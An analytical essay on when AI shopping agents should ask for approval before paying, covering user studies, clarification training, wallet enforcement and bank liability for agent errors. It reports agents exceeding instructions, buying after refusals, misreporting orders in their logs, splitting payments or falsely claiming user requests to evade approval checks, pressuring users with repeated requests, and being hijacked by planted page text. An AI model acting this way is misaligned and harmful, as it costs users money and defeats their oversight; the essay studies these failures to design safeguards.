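Yan's experiment is the closest to shopping. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what they had asked for, including buying a $12 travel insurance policy and a $25 airport lounge pass. One group had to approve each action. For a second group, a separate model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The last group set rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending money and three other kinds of action.

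The table applies these results to the $110 non-refundable shoes, keeping *p* at 0.05 and *c* at $1. For Yan's groups, *d* is the share of purchase requests, for the insurance or the lounge pass, that participants refused.

| Source of *d* | *d* | What asking saves | Worth $1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan, approving every action | 0.66 | $3.63 | Yes |
| Yan, a model refers some actions | 0.56 | $3.08 | Yes |
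| Yan, rules set in advance | 0.39 | $2.15 | Yes |
| Anthropic, early in a session | 0.17 | $0.94 | No |
| Anthropic, after 50 or more requests | 0.05 | $0.28 | No |

None of these values directly measures how carefully shoppers would review an agent's purchase requests. Some of Yan's participants may have wanted the insurance, so approving it wasn't always a failure to notice. Anthropic's testers were reading code on someone else's project, and the company was arguing for a product that asks less often. Shoppers also see far fewer requests than programmers do. A purchase request is probably more like a request to approve a plan in Claude Code than one to run a command. Users reject 39% of those plans, which suggests that people do read requests that are rare and cover something they care about.

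When *d* is very low, asking isn't worthwhile under the rule, but that doesn't mean the agent should buy. A user who approves everything needs some other protection, such as a hard limit or a separate check.

A needless question costs more than *c* if it makes the user less careful later. If one extra question lowers *d* by 0.01 for the next ten non-refundable $110 orders, it adds 10 × 0.05 × 0.01 × $110 = $0.55 to the expected loss. But asking fewer questions doesn't necessarily help. In Yan's study, the group with rules saw an average of 10.9 requests instead of 18 but stopped fewer of the unwanted actions. Eighteen requests may be too few to cause fatigue, and people who had already chosen "ask" may have felt they had taken care of the matter.

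### What people miss when they do look

Even careful users miss mistakes when they rely on the agent's description of its own work. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues watched 12 people use Magentic-UI, a research agent that operates a browser. One participant used it to order a pizza and two sides. The agent's log listed all three items and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), Zhou, Roy and colleagues saw the same kind of error in travel planning, where the log gave the start date as July 4 but the screen showed July 9.

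Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it but weren't meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. The study had only 12 participants, but it is a reason not to assume that a better confirmation screen will raise *d* very much.

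The timing of the question also matters. Zhou and colleagues calculated when a user should check a long task, weighing the time each check takes against the time lost if an early mistake spoils the later steps. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes ten steps without error only about 60% of the time. In their experiment with 48 people, 81% preferred checks along the way to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.5% less time with the intermediate checks. For a basket of groceries, that could mean confirming the list before the agent starts shopping. The calculation includes only time, so the agent should still ask before an expensive purchase.

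### Questions about what the user wants

A clarifying question, such as "What size do you wear?", can lower *p* and prevent a mistake that a confirmation could catch only after the agent had made it. Shopping agents ask too few of these questions. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) gave agents vague requests like "Find me milks & creams" and a simulated shopper who would reveal the dietary needs, package size or price limit only if asked. The agents obtained 31% of the missing requirements, even with no limit on questions.

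Zhang and colleagues then capped the number of questions agents could ask in four kinds of customer-service task, including shopping. Caps of one, two and three questions cut the burden on the user by 73%, 52% and 36%. The agents kept 86–94% of their task score, but this overstates how well the caps worked, because agents that asked nothing already did fairly well. The capped agents kept only 49%, 71% and 80% of the improvement that came from asking. Confirmations that the task's rules required didn't count toward the cap, which seems right for payments.

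The quality of a model's questions matters more than their number. On telephone-support tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per conversation and gained 5.5 points, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. When human judges compared conversations with equal numbers of questions, they found those with needless questions more tiring, but the length of the questions made little difference.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a version of Dong's calculation. It didn't reduce the burden on users, and three GPT models working under the same cap chose less valuable questions with it than without it. The two papers used different tasks and models, so this doesn't refute the theory, but it suggests that *p* × *d* × *L* > *c* is safer as a guide for developers than as a calculation for the model to do at checkout.

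Questions can also steer what a user buys. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* describes a questioner that asks about a sponsored product's best feature but not the competitor's, so a user can answer honestly and still end up with the sponsor's product.

### Three policies

The case for asking before every payment is stronger than the research on approval fatigue suggests. Few people buy dozens of things a day, so they may well read each request. A wallet can enforce the rule by withholding the card until the user approves, so nobody has to trust the model to judge its own work. The user can also refuse a purchase for reasons they never thought to mention. But the agent can't buy anything while the user is asleep.

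Users can avoid approving every purchase by giving permission in advance, so that the agent asks only when a purchase falls outside it. A user might allow anything under $120 from three shops that take returns, and ordinary software can check those conditions. Few people seem eager to use such permissions, though. In Yan's study, 31 of 35 participants chose "ask" as their rule for spending money, which meant approving purchases one at a time.

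A model that decides for itself can consider things no rule mentions, such as a snowboard the user already owns. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review by Michael and Roesner of 21 proposals and five commercial agents, found that users often have to choose between constant permission requests and an automated reviewer they barely control. Automated review can still work well. Anthropic's separate checking model blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in its test, and human testers caught only six that it missed. In Yan's study, a model referred all seven unrequested actions to participants, who approved them 46% of the time.

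A shopping mistake rarely looks dangerous, and an agent that has misread a size has no sign that its purchase is wrong. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, so that the agent should act in one and stop or ask in the other. The best of 17 models got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs. Some agents cancelled a flight before detecting that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. Newer models may do better, but models that were good at ordinary tasks weren't reliably good at stopping or asking when they should.

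| Case | Always ask | Ask outside an advance permission | Let the model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: wrong size, $110 | Stops it if the user sees the real size and notices | Misses it, unless software also checks the size | Probably misses it, since the model made the mistake |
| B: $165, over the limit | Very likely stops it | Stops it or asks | Should ask, but might decide the better shoes are worth it |
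| C: $110 after the user changed their mind | Stops it | Misses it until someone cancels the permission | Depends on whether the model saw and remembers the message |
| D: $118, misleading page | Often misses it, because the user may see the same false description | Misses it | Might spot the trick, or fall for it |

Case D is hard for all three. If planted text hijacks the agent, a model that decides for itself when to ask may not ask, while a wallet that withholds the card will at least show the user the purchase.

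To see what the choice costs over a year, suppose a user's agent makes 100 purchases. Ninety are returnable, with a return cost of $8, and ten are non-refundable at $110. With *p* = 0.05 and *d* = 0.5, the expected yearly cost of mistakes and interruptions is:

| Policy | If *c* = $1 | If *c* = $0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | $91.00 | $91.00 |
| Ask every time | $145.50 | $50.50 |
| Ask only about the ten non-refundable purchases | $73.50 | $64.00 |

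Whether a model should always ask or ask selectively depends mostly on how much an interruption bothers the user. Asking every time is better only if that annoyance is valued at less than 20 cents a question. Even at 5 cents, it loses its advantage if fatigue from the 90 extra questions pushes *d* below about 0.35.

Since people differ on this and nobody knows *p* for a new agent, the sensible default is to ask before every payment and let users relax that with a specific permission, such as one for returnable items under $50. The model may use its own judgment to add a question when something looks odd, but it should never skip one that the user's settings require.

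### What the agent should do

Before a purchase that needs approval, the user should see something like this:

| Detail | What the user sees |
|---|---|
| Item | One pair of running shoes, size 8. **You asked for size 9.** |
| Seller | The shop's name, and whether the user has bought there before |
| Total | $110, including delivery and tax |
| Renewal | None |
| Returns | Within 30 days, $8 postage |
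| If you don't answer | No purchase |

The first line is the most useful because it points out the difference, so the user doesn't have to look for it. If the shop doesn't give its return terms, the agent should say so and treat the sale as final.

A user's approval covers only the specific purchase they agreed to. If the item, seller, total, renewal terms or return terms change, the agent has to ask again. *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) describes a system in which each confirmation permits one action, and any change to the action or its consequences requires a new confirmation. Agents can't be relied on to notice such changes. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (2026), GPT-5.1 consistently failed to detect when a shop had changed the price, and it went on to checkout.

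Nothing a seller writes can count as the user's permission, even a claim on a product page that the customer has "pre-approved express delivery". An agent can mistake a seller's text for the user's permission even when the seller is honest. Zhang and colleagues found that an agent with a memory sometimes treated options on a product page as things the user had already chosen. A user who answers a question, for example by giving their shoe size, hasn't given permission to buy either.

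The agent shouldn't split an order to stay under a limit. If a shop requires separate orders, the agent can explain that and ask the user once about the total.

When the agent asks for approval, it should treat silence or an out-of-office reply as a no. It can keep the basket and send one reminder if the price is about to change. The user will sometimes miss a bargain this way, but that is usually easier to accept than an unwanted purchase.

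After buying, the agent should compare the order confirmation with the original request. If something is wrong, it should tell the user at once and start fixing it. Many shops cancel an order for free before they ship it, which brings *L* close to zero. If the shoes have already shipped, the agent can open the return and prepare the label, but the user should decide whether to send the shoes back, since the user may like them. Acting quickly also protects the user legally, because keeping goods after learning of the mistake can count as approving the purchase.

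### Training and scoring

Instructions alone may not teach a model when to ask. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, gave a small model questions about financial tables, some of them ambiguous. When they prompted it to decide for itself whether to ask, it asked for clarification more often on the clear questions (41%) than on the ambiguous ones (33%).

The model was then trained with a bonus of 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous question and a penalty of 0.3 for failing to. Asking about a clear question also brought a penalty of 0.3, while answering one directly earned no bonus. A separate reward depended on how much the user's reply improved the chance of a right answer. After training, the model asked for clarification on 87% of the ambiguous questions and 26% of the clear ones. That is a big improvement, but a shopper would still find it annoying to be questioned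 about one in four clear requests.

In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025) told a model the numerical penalty for asking a question and subtracted it from the model's reward each time it asked. The trained model asked more when the penalty was lower, including at values it hadn't seen in training. Prompted models did not adjust to the penalty. A shopping agent trained this way could follow a user's own setting for the penalty, *c*.

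For purchases, the reward could be the value of getting the right item, minus any loss the user can't recover, minus *c* for each question. The simulated user has to be realistic. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), a cooperative simulated user revealed more whenever the agent asked if there was anything else, so the agent learned to repeat that vague question. The researchers had to train with a stricter simulated user. A simulated shopper should also miss some mistakes, as real people do, so the agent learns to make mistakes obvious. And developers shouldn't reward the agent just for getting a yes, because that could teach it to write reassuring questions.

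Training tasks should come in pairs, as in AgentAbstain, so that an agent can't do well by always asking or never asking. One pair might differ only in whether the sale is final. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) lists useful things to vary: return terms, the price as a share of the budget, an unrated seller, low stock and missing evidence about the product. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) adds situations in which the user says to ask before booking, or an old note about their preferences conflicts with what they want now. Each situation has a hidden record of the questions the agent must ask.

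A score can then count both kinds of error in dollars. With the earlier numbers, failing to ask about the non-refundable shoes costs $2.75 − $1 = $1.75 on average, and a needless question about the returnable pair costs $1 − $0.20 = $0.80. Over 50 tasks of each kind:

| Agent | Missed questions | Needless questions | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 50 | 0 | $87.50 |
| Always asks | 0 | 50 | $40.00 |
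| Asks selectively | 5 | 10 | $16.75 |

An agent that exceeds a stated limit, buys after a refusal or asks only after paying has failed the task, however small the sum, and that failure shouldn't be averaged with other results. Such failures aren't rare in tests. *ShopSimulator* (2026) found that nearly 80% of Claude Sonnet 4's errors in pressing "buy now" involved buying without confirming the details or after the user had explicitly said no.

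### What to enforce outside the model

Training should teach the model to notice ambiguity, ask useful questions and report its mistakes honestly, because ordinary software can't do those things well. Anything that software can check shouldn't depend on training. The wallet should release the card only after the user says yes, and only for the purchase shown on the approval screen. Software should build that screen from the shop's checkout, check that the final order matches what the user approved, and cancel the request if the user doesn't answer.

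The limit on split orders belongs there too. In *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), splitting a payment into small pieces got past the system every time when it checked only single payments, and never when it also checked their total. In the same tests, an agent claimed the user had asked for something, and the system accepted the claim and skipped the approval. The record of the user's requests therefore has to come from the user's own messages.

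Software should also limit how often an agent can ask. A hijacked agent could keep sending the same request until the user gives in. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, this always worked against a simulated approver without a limit. With a limit, it still worked 45–60% of the time, so after a refusal or two the wallet should block the purchase until the user restarts it themselves.

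## Who should pay when an agent exceeds its instructions

Even well-enforced limits let some bad purchases through. In October and November 2026, several large American banks changed their terms so that customers would usually bear these losses.

### What the banks tell customers

Under Wells Fargo's new online agreement, which took effect on November 24, an outside AI agent's instructions "are deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you" (quoted in Faisal, *Wells Fargo's New Rule*, 2026). The customer has to keep the agent within its authority, and the bank doesn't review the agent's transactions, even if someone has manipulated what the agent reads. Wells Fargo's summary for customers, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), has gentler wording: requests made through an agent "may be treated as if they came directly from you".

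Wells Fargo already had a similar rule for people. Under the May version of its *Online Access Agreement* (2026), transactions by someone the customer had appointed counted as authorized, "including those you did not want or intend". But the bank also offers tools that limit what an appointed person can see and do. Its list of November changes includes no such tools for outside AI agents, though the bank can block an agent or make customers register it.

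Other banks try to keep agents out. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Citi doesn't let outside agents log in or make transactions, and that JPMorgan Chase won't admit them until it has built its own protective tools. If customers let an agent in anyway, JPMorgan's terms of October 27 make them responsible for all risks and losses, including those from actions nobody intended, according to *Bankerna* (Colliander, 2026). *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* (Hindustan Times, 2026) describes similar warnings from all three banks.

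| Bank | Can an outside agent log in? | Who bears the loss if one does? |
|---|---|---|
| Wells Fargo | Yes, unless the bank blocks it | The customer |
| Citi | No, though some services can read account data | The customer, even if someone hacks the agent |
| JPMorgan Chase | No | The customer |
| Bank of America | Restricted while the bank works out who is liable | Possibly the customer |
| PNC | PNC restricts unauthorized transfers and payments by AI | Its chief executive wants developers to share responsibility |

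These terms mainly concern agents that log in to online banking. Most shopping agents don't need to, because they pay with a saved card or a token. For their purchases, the customer's card agreement would matter more, and under Wells Fargo's May version it overrode the online agreement in most conflicts. The new terms therefore matter most for agents that pay by bank transfer, though a bank could try to apply the phrase "initiated and authorized directly by you" more widely.

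### Where the law overrides the terms

Citi's terms on hacking are the harshest. According to Colliander, the customer bears the damage even if the AI tool is hacked or leaks their login details. But consumers can't waive their rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, so if a thief steals the login from the tool and makes a transfer, Regulation E's usual limits on the customer's loss should still apply. The law is less clear if planted text causes the agent itself to pay. Wells Fargo and JPMorgan both say their terms apply only as far as the law allows.

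Wells Fargo also requires customers to revoke an agent's permission in time, keep proof, and show it to the bank on request. The bank told the trade newspaper American Banker that customers can revoke permission outside its systems, where it can't always see them do it. That justifies requiring customers to notify the bank, as American law already does, but once they have, their protection shouldn't also depend on proving that they switched the agent off.

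Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked about a customer who can show that they told the agent to stop, but it carried on. This is case C in the running-shoe example. Under Wells Fargo's terms, the customer remains responsible until the bank hears about it.

Few customers are likely to test these terms in court. Wells Fargo's May agreement requires binding arbitration for most disputes and waives class actions, and the bank's list of November changes doesn't mention a change to either provision. Someone who has lost $110 probably won't start an arbitration alone, so many customers may accept an unenforceable term.

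Regulators can act before a customer complains. California is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting these losses to customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026). PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) describes the same concern among regulators more broadly. California may first have to establish how far its law applies to these banks, since all five in the table have national charters and answer mainly to federal regulators.

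Albu reported in October that regulators had privately welcomed the banks' restrictions on agents. This is consistent with the scrutiny in December, because blocking an agent prevents losses, while a liability term only determines who bears them.

### Why banks might want agents out anyway

*Banks Are Freaking Out Over Personal AI Agents Accessing Customer Accounts* (Barmann, 2026) relays reports of customers' agents that appeared to exceed their permission, for example by contacting customer service for the user. But the scale of the problem seems small. Charles Schwab's chief executive, Richard Wurster, gets a daily count of blocked agents and says "it's not many". Morgan Stanley has banned all third-party access, though it had no evidence of rogue agents on its platforms.

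Banks also have a financial reason to keep agents out. Albu cites the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, who expects agents to move idle cash into accounts that pay 3.3–5%. The average American checking account pays 0.1%. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest, and paying 3% on them would cost about $47 billion a year, close to half the banks' combined earnings.

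An agent that buys running shoes doesn't threaten those deposits, but a bank that blocks every outside login stops it along with agents that look for higher interest rates. The blocks therefore aren't good evidence of how dangerous banks think shopping agents are.

### Five possible answers

*A Theory of Loss Allocation for Consumer Payments* (Robert Cooter and Edward Rubin, 1987) argues that a payment loss should fall on someone who can spread it or prevent it at low cost, and that the rule for assigning the loss should be inexpensive to apply. When an AI agent makes the purchase, these aims can favor placing the loss on different companies.

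**The customer pays.** The customer chose the agent, wrote the instruction and decided how much money the agent could access. If somebody else always covers the loss, the customer has less reason to set a limit or read a confirmation. Making the customer pay also means that people who never use agents don't have to pay for the mistakes of those who do.

This argument works best when the customer has good controls. According to XOOMAR, agent accounts at the investment app Robinhood keep the agent's money separate, enforce hard spending limits and include a one-tap shutoff. In return, the customer assumes "all risk for orders placed by your AI agent". A customer who puts $200 in such an account knows they can lose at most $200.

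But customers can't compare error rates that no developer publishes, and they can't repair the software. Suppose a developer could spend $200,000 on a shoe-size check that prevents one wrong pair in every 100 purchases. If each wrong pair costs $8 to return, the check would save $800,000 over 10 million purchases. If users bear the losses, the developer saves nothing directly. Competition might still push it to build the check, but the employees in Anthropic's trading experiment didn't notice that weaker agents were getting them worse deals.

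**The issuer pays.** An issuer can spread losses over millions of accounts, and it already investigates disputes. Liability would also give it a reason to improve its controls. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* quotes no bank that claims to have finished this work. Meena Athinathan of the consulting firm Cognizant says that identity checks only at login and limits on sharing fraud signals are holding banks back.

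The weakness is that an issuer can prevent overspending if it knows the limit, but can do very little about an order in the wrong size except refuse agents altogether. Backbase's *Who's liable when a customer's AI agent authorizes the wrong payment?* (2026), from a banking software company, places the liability gap with the bank rather than the customer. The bank may get the complaint, since an angry customer will call it, but the November terms are meant to keep it from having to pay.

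**The developer pays.** PNC's chief executive, Bill Demchak, argues for this in The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026). He compares technology companies to children with a new toy and wants them to be responsible for accidents with other people's money. Demchak has an interest in this answer, because if developers don't pay, banks are the obvious alternative. But he's right that the developer has the most control over how often the agent makes mistakes. The developer also has the user's instruction and the agent's log, which an investigator needs to work out what happened.

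Developers may object to liability because they earn little or nothing from each sale, so a free shopping agent would have to start charging users to cover the risk. One bad software update might bankrupt a small developer. Liability could also make agents ask too many questions, since developers can protect themselves by getting users to approve everything. If approval always moves the loss back to the user, developers will have a reason to collect approvals that nobody reads.

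**The merchant pays.** A shop controls its product page and can reduce the risk of false descriptions by checking it. It can also restock unworn size 8 shoes, which may still be worth $110 to the shop but are worth almost nothing to a user who wears size 9. Taking the shoes back is often the cheapest way to reduce the loss, even when the shop did nothing wrong.

Making the shop bear the whole loss is harder to justify. It can't see a private $120 limit, and a restaurant can't resell a delivered meal. Shops would raise prices for everyone or turn agents away. Amazon already blocks Muse, and United Airlines told customers it would limit ticket purchases by AI, according to The Korea Daily.

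**A fund or insurer pays.** Pooling losses is most useful when they are rare and large, like the reported $8,000 purchase of courses. It works poorly for small losses such as return postage, because handling a claim can cost more than the postage.

In the earlier hypothetical, the user's agent makes 100 purchases a year without asking and gets 5% of them wrong. The expected annual loss is $91, made up of $36 in return postage and $55 for goods the user can't return. If each claim costs $15 to handle, insuring against both losses costs $166 a year, or $1.66 per purchase. Insuring only the goods the user can't return costs $62.50 a year, and the user still pays the expected $36 in postage.

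Insurance can also weaken a developer's reason to improve. Suppose one developer's agent gets 2% of non-refundable $110 orders wrong and another's gets 8% wrong, and both make the same number of purchases. The losses average $2.20 and $8.80 per purchase. If an insurer charges both developers $5.50 per purchase, the second developer pays $3.30 less than the losses its agent causes. Premiums should therefore be based on each developer's error record.

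Insurance against AI errors exists, but mostly for businesses. In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began covering companies against costly chatbot errors through a policy developed by Armilla, a start-up. Later that year, several large insurers asked American regulators to let them exclude AI claims from business policies. American Express has promised cover for agent errors, which would be closer to what a shopper needs.

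### Who could prevent each mistake

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that a loss should often fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. In the shoe example, who that is depends on the mistake.

| Case | Cheapest prevention | Who should usually pay |
|---|---|---|
| A: wrong size, $110 | Compare the basket with the request before paying | The developer, for any loss that remains after a return |
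| B: $165, over the $120 limit | Refuse to release more than $120 | The wallet or issuer if it had the limit, otherwise the developer |
| C: $110 after the user said stop | Cancel the token when the user withdraws permission | The developer once the user tells it, or the issuer once it has notice and time to act |
| D: $118, false description | Describe the shoes truthfully | The merchant |
| D: $118, planted text | Keep text on a page from triggering a payment | The developer, with a claim against the attacker |

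The user should pay in some versions of case A. If the request never mentioned a size, the developer had no size to check the basket against, although a good agent would have asked for one. If a clear screen showed size 8 beside the user's request for size 9, a user who approved it could easily have prevented the mistake. An approval should count for less if the screen hid the difference, or if the agent asked for so many approvals that nobody could be expected to read them.

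In the planted-text case, the merchant might share the loss if it knew about the text and left it up. A shop with thousands of customer reviews can scan them for suspicious instructions more easily than each user can. But it can't know what text will fool each agent, so the developer still seems the better choice to bear the loss.

A user who installs an open-source agent and connects it to a card has taken on the developer's role and should normally bear the loss, unless a separate wallet failed to enforce the user's spending limit.

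### False claims

Any refund rule gives some people a reason to lie. Suppose an agent gets 5% of purchases wrong, and 2% of its correct purchases lead to a false claim. Every 100 purchases would produce, on average, five genuine claims and 1.9 false ones, so more than a quarter of the claims would be false.

If users must return the goods, they gain little by falsely claiming that the agent exceeded its instructions. This requirement doesn't work for food, hotel stays or digital courses, so somebody has to compare those purchases with the user's original request.

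The developer can most easily compare the user's request with what the agent bought, but a developer that has to pay also has a reason to lose the log or interpret it in its own favour. One solution is to give the user a signed copy of the request and treat a missing log as evidence against the developer. Without those records, issuers and merchants would judge claims less accurately, either refunding too many false ones or refusing too many honest ones.

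Having users pay a small fixed amount of each loss would also discourage trivial claims. If the amount were $10, a user would absorb the $8 postage on returned shoes but recover $100 of a non-refundable $110 purchase. But developers would have no financial reason to prevent errors that cost each user less than $10, however many there were. A regulator could address this by looking at total losses instead of individual claims.

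### Banks' own agents

Banks are building their own agents while keeping others out. Colliander reports that Citi's new terms don't apply to the bank's own AI agents. If customers bear all the losses from outside agents but get refunds when the bank's agent errs, they have a reason to choose the bank's agent even if it makes more mistakes.

A bank can justify some of that difference because it can monitor its own software and stop a payment before it goes out, while it may know nothing about an agent that logs in with a customer's password. That reason no longer applies when an outside agent uses a restricted token and gives the bank the same information as the bank's own software would.

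Making the issuing bank pay for every agent's mistakes could reduce competition further, because the bank would have an even stronger reason to admit only its own agent. Making the developer pay is more neutral, since the bank would pay for its own agent's errors and Meta would pay for Muse's. This rule still favours companies large enough to absorb losses, so smaller developers would need affordable insurance.

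Registration can become another barrier. A bank needs to know which company to charge when an agent makes a mistake, but it shouldn't be able to use registration to exclude a rival that meets the same security standard. A card network or an independent body would be a better choice to run the register than a bank that sells a competing agent.

### Proposals and existing models

Europe's PSD2 is a useful model because it separates who refunds the customer from who bears the final loss. It covers licensed companies that initiate transfers from a customer's bank account. If a payment made through one of them is unauthorized, the bank refunds the customer first. If the company was at fault, it must then compensate the bank immediately. The company must also hold professional insurance or a comparable guarantee, so the bank is less likely to bear the loss if a small company goes bankrupt.

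If this were extended to shopping agents, a user would deal only with the issuer, which would then recover the money from the developer. The definition of a compensable error would also have to be broadened, because the wrong-size purchase in case A probably counts as authorized under current law.

Since October 2024, when a fraudster tricks a consumer in Britain into making a bank transfer, the sending and receiving banks have usually had to share the refund equally, up to £85,000. This gives both banks a reason to stop the fraud. A bank can deduct up to £100 and can refuse customers who were grossly negligent, with exceptions for vulnerable people. The scheme doesn't cover card payments or honest mistakes, but a similar split could suit a planted-text attack in which both the developer and the wallet provider missed warning signs.

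In the United States, consumer groups including the National Consumer Law Center supported the Protecting Consumers From Payment Scams Act, a 2024 bill that would have extended Regulation E's protection to payments that fraudsters trick consumers into making. The bill would not have helped in cases A or B. It might have helped in case D, although a bank could have argued that the fraudster tricked the software, not the consumer.

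The main legislative proposals on agents themselves deal less directly with who pays. The European Digital Fairness Act would require agents to follow the user's confirmation settings, while Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act would require records of what certain agents do. Both would make it easier to show that a developer was at fault, but neither would guarantee the user a prompt refund.

Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose a test that could fill part of this gap. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), they argue that the law should judge AI by objective standards of conduct, since programs don't have intentions the law can rely on. For a shopping agent, a court could ask whether a reasonably careful human assistant would have made the same purchase. Such an assistant wouldn't order size 8 when told to buy size 9, so the developer would pay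 if the agent did. The test is less helpful for a vague request such as "a really nice laptop", which a human assistant could also get wrong.

According to Albu, officials see a need for clearer law on how customers authorize autonomous software and who is liable when it errs. Until that law exists, banks can reduce the problem without deciding every hard case. They could accept agents that use restricted tokens, let customers cancel those tokens in the banking app, and pay when an agent spends more than its token allows. Banks are the companies that can make the spending limit work, and if it does, paying for overspending would cost them little.
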